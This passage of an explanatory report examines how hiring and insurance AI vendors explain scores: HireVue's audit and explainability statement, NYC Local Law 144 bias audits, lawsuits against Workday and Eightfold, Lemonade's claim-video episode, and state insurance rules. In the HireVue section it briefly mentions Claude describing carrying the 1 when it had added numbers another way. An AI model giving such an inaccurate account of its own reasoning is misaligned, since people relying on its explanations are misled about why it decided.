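Engler wrote that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. The company replied, in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that its press release had specified the scenario, that ORCAA had asked to focus on just one, and that this one overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. The first point is fair, since anyone who read the full press release would have known that the audit concerned early-career hiring. But the company called the scenario representative when its auditor had specifically warned that it might not be. By 2026, HireVue had also dropped the mention of early careers.

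The audit was also less thorough than the word "audit" suggests. ORCAA interviewed staff, a client and groups representing minority and autistic candidates, and reviewed HireVue's documents. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, though Zuloaga said that HireVue had not restricted its access. ORCAA accepted the company's word that it had made the promised fixes. Engler contrasts this with an audit of another vendor, Pymetrics, in which academics examined source code and tested models with their own data. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that people had to sign a legal agreement before reading HireVue's eight-page report.

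Yet the audit did some good by prompting an analysis of the recordings that the software set aside for a human because they contained too little speech. The software set recordings aside at different rates for different ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, and HireVue changed its procedure. ORCAA also gave the company credit for volunteering, as most companies have no such audit.

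ORCAA's finding was about bias, and even a complete bias audit would not have explained anyone's score. ORCAA did report, however, that some candidates did not understand what the assessment was "looking for".

### What the explainability statement explains

HireVue (2022) published its first *AI Explainability Statement* in March 2022, after Britain's data protection regulator had reviewed it. The company has updated it since. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how the software scores an interview:

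1. A transcription program turns the candidate's speech into text. On average it gets fewer than one word in ten wrong in American English.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers. HireVue has 19 versions of this model, one for each quality that it measures, such as adaptability or teamwork.
3. A formula converts the 768 numbers into a score. HireVue fitted it to the scores that trained people had given to similar answers, using a scale with five levels from novice to expert.

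The document is useful to candidates and customers. Candidates can learn from it that the software does not use their face, their tone of voice or the room behind them, and that they may ask for a person to rate their answers instead. It also explains to customers how HireVue tests for bias. All of this is level 2 understanding, which is knowledge of how the makers built the system.

The explanation is weakest in the second step. Unlike the inputs to a typical credit model, which people chose and labelled, the 768 numbers have no labels, so knowing which of them lowered a score would not help. HireVue writes that explaining a score is "essentially a task of describing the Competency being measured" and the level the candidate reached. That description only restates the score in words, so a candidate who asks why she got "developing" for communication will learn what the rating means, but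 not what led to it.

To go further, HireVue removes one sentence or phrase from an answer at a time and scores the rest again:

effect of a sentence = score of the whole answer − score without that sentence

In the adaptability model, phrases such as "handle change very easily" mattered, which is reassuring because a human rater would notice them too. But the method can mislead as an explanation of one person's score when the candidate makes the same point twice. Suppose an answer scores 4.0, removing either of two similar sentences lowers it to 3.9, and removing both lowers it to 3.0. The method gives each sentence an effect of 0.1, although together they account for a full point. Shapley values, which average a sentence's effect over every order of removal, would give each sentence 0.5.

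In the 2026 guide, HireVue answers the question "Is the model explainable?" by saying that this kind of analysis identifies the sentences that "drove the score", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. HireVue also says that another of its products, which uses Anthropic's Claude, can write a narrative explanation of a score from the transcript. That explanation comes from a different model than the one that produced the score. It could quote the candidate accurately and still be wrong about why she scored badly, just as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers another way.

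The guide also tells technical reviewers that "There is no single black-box model dependency", because the system consists of separate components. Separate components make faults easier to find, but a component can still be opaque. The language model in the second step, for example, is a neural network that turns an answer into numbers, and nobody has identified what those numbers represent.

HireVue also defends its scores with evidence of *validity*, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The industrial psychologist Richard Landers compared its methods with professional and federal standards for hiring tests, in a second audit that HireVue (2021) published, and found no critical weakness. If a test is valid, an employer has a good reason to use it even if nobody can explain each score. HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its software's scores and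 those of human raters, across 99,411 ratings. Squaring it gives

0.69² ≈ 0.48

so the software's scores account for about half of the variation in the human ones. HireVue says that this equals or beats published research, and human raters disagree among themselves too. But it is hard to square with the company's statement that the scores are "highly similar" to an expert's. Nor does agreement with raters show that the people they rated highly do better at work.

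A candidate who wants to challenge the result has to go to the employer, because HireVue says it makes no hiring decisions. The employer can ask HireVue for details. Employers also control what candidates see. HireVue says in its 2026 guide that it gives a feedback report to every candidate it assesses, but according to its 2025 statement, employers can switch the report off. The company recommends leaving the report on but hiding the numerical scores.

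Vendors often cite trade secrets as a reason to disclose less. HireVue (2024) called its statement a significant departure from an industry norm of "fiercely protecting intellectual property". Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, argued in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that publishing the algorithms would not help. He was probably right about candidates, since a list of weights would give them only level 1 understanding. An auditor could do much more with the model and examine it under a confidentiality agreement, as the academics did at Pymetrics.

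### New York City's disclosure law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

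The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

If an employer selects 20 per cent of male applicants and 15 per cent of female applicants, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign of discrimination.

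An explanation has to identify what counted for or against one person, which the audit doesn't do because it compares groups. An employer that picked its staff by lottery would have ratios close to 1 and pass the audit easily, although it would have no reasons for its choices. If the transcription program garbled a woman's answer, a tool with perfect ratios could still score her unfairly, and she would not find out from the audit or the notice.

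The calculation can also miss discrimination. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, it has selected 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.25.

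*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A cautious auditor and a lenient one could therefore examine the same tool very differently.

Few employers have published an audit or a notice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice.

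The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. They also suggested that this discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it.

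In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. A summary of the audit on the site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says that applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, so they seldom complain. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so enforcement may become stricter. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but it still wouldn't give applicants reasons for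 individual rejections.

### Lawsuits over hidden scores

Applicants have begun going to court for information that disclosure laws don't give them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

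Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. That ruling determined whom to notify of the case and did not decide whether the claim was valid. Two months later she ruled that the group included people screened by HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. Workday denies discriminating, and no court is known to have decided whether its software did.

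Mobley can win without explaining how the software works. He can rely on statistics showing that it disproportionately rejected older applicants, and the court can order Workday to hand over the records. An explanation would matter more to Workday's defence, which would be stronger if the company could show which job-related factors produced any disparity.

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in California. They allege that Eightfold scored how well each applicant matched a job from 0 to 5 and gave the scores to employers without showing them to the applicants. They argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If so, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute any errors. The CFPB took a similar view of hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew that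 guidance in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit. Eightfold replied that it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide. Even if the job seekers win, applicants would be entitled to see and correct their files, but not to learn how the model weighed the information in them.

### Lemonade's videos

Lemonade, an American insurer that sells through an app, asks customers who make a claim to record a video describing what happened. In May 2021 the company said on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for signs of fraud and could "pick up non-verbal cues that traditional insurers can't". Readers objected that a customer might lose a claim because of a disability, an accent or skin colour.

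Within days Lemonade deleted what it called an "awful thread". It wrote that it did not use, and was not trying to build, AI that denied claims because of someone's physical or personal features, and that it never let AI reject a claim automatically. It said "non-verbal cues" had been a bad choice of words for facial recognition software that flagged claims by the same person under different names.

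HireVue had admitted analysing expressions but denied using faces to identify people, whereas Lemonade now said it used faces for identification and denied analysing expressions. Comparing faces to catch a customer with two names is a much more modest use of video than judging dishonesty from someone's manner, which has little scientific support. If Lemonade's later account is true, its earlier one was clearly overstated. But it had a commercial reason to impress investors with the earlier account and to calm customers with the later one, and it published nothing that would let outsiders test either. In 2022 Lemonade agreed to pay $4 million to settle customers' claims that it had collected their facial data without proper consent, but the settlement did not establish how the software had used the data.

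### What insurers must explain

State regulators have since told insurers what they expect. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of all the states, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. The bulletin takes effect only in states that issue it, and about half had done so by the end of 2025. Colorado passed a law, SB 21-169, in 2021 and wrote detailed rules for life insurers in 2023. New York's Department of Financial Services sent insurers a circular letter in July 2024 about how they decide whom to insure and how much to charge.

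| Rule | What the insurer must explain, and to whom | Whether a vendor's secrecy is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | To regulators who ask, how it governs and tests its AI. To consumers, that it uses AI, with an appropriate level of further information | No. The insurer should check its vendors and, where it can, obtain contracts that let it audit them |
| Colorado | To the state's commissioner, how it uses outside data and models. To consumers who ask, enough to act on an adverse decision | No. The insurer remains responsible for a vendor's work |
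| New York circular letter | To the applicant, the specific reasons for a refusal or a higher price, and the source of the information | No. The letter rules out this excuse explicitly |

New York's letter comes closest to lending law. Suppose a life insurer refuses an applicant because of a vendor's risk score, which is based on court records and shopping habits. The insurer has to identify the information behind the refusal, such as a particular court record, and say where it came from, not just say that the score was too high. If the vendor won't reveal those details, the insurer can't lawfully refuse anyone based on the score, so it has a strong reason to buy from another vendor. As in lending, an accurate post-hoc explanation would be enough.

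Under the NAIC bulletin, by contrast, insurers explain their use of AI mostly to regulators. A policyholder may learn only that the insurer uses AI, but regulators can demand documents that customers would never see, including test results and the terms of vendor contracts.

Since October 2025, Colorado's rules have also covered car and health insurance. In 2026 a group of states began testing a common set of NAIC questions about insurers' use of AI, which should make it harder for a company to give each regulator a different account. New York is not known to have changed its letter.

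The New York letter covers only underwriting and pricing, so it would not apply to software like Lemonade's, which checks claims for fraud. The NAIC bulletin and Colorado's law do cover claims. If an insurer made Lemonade's boast today in a state that has issued the bulletin, a regulator could ask for the insurer's records of what the software measures and how the company tested it.
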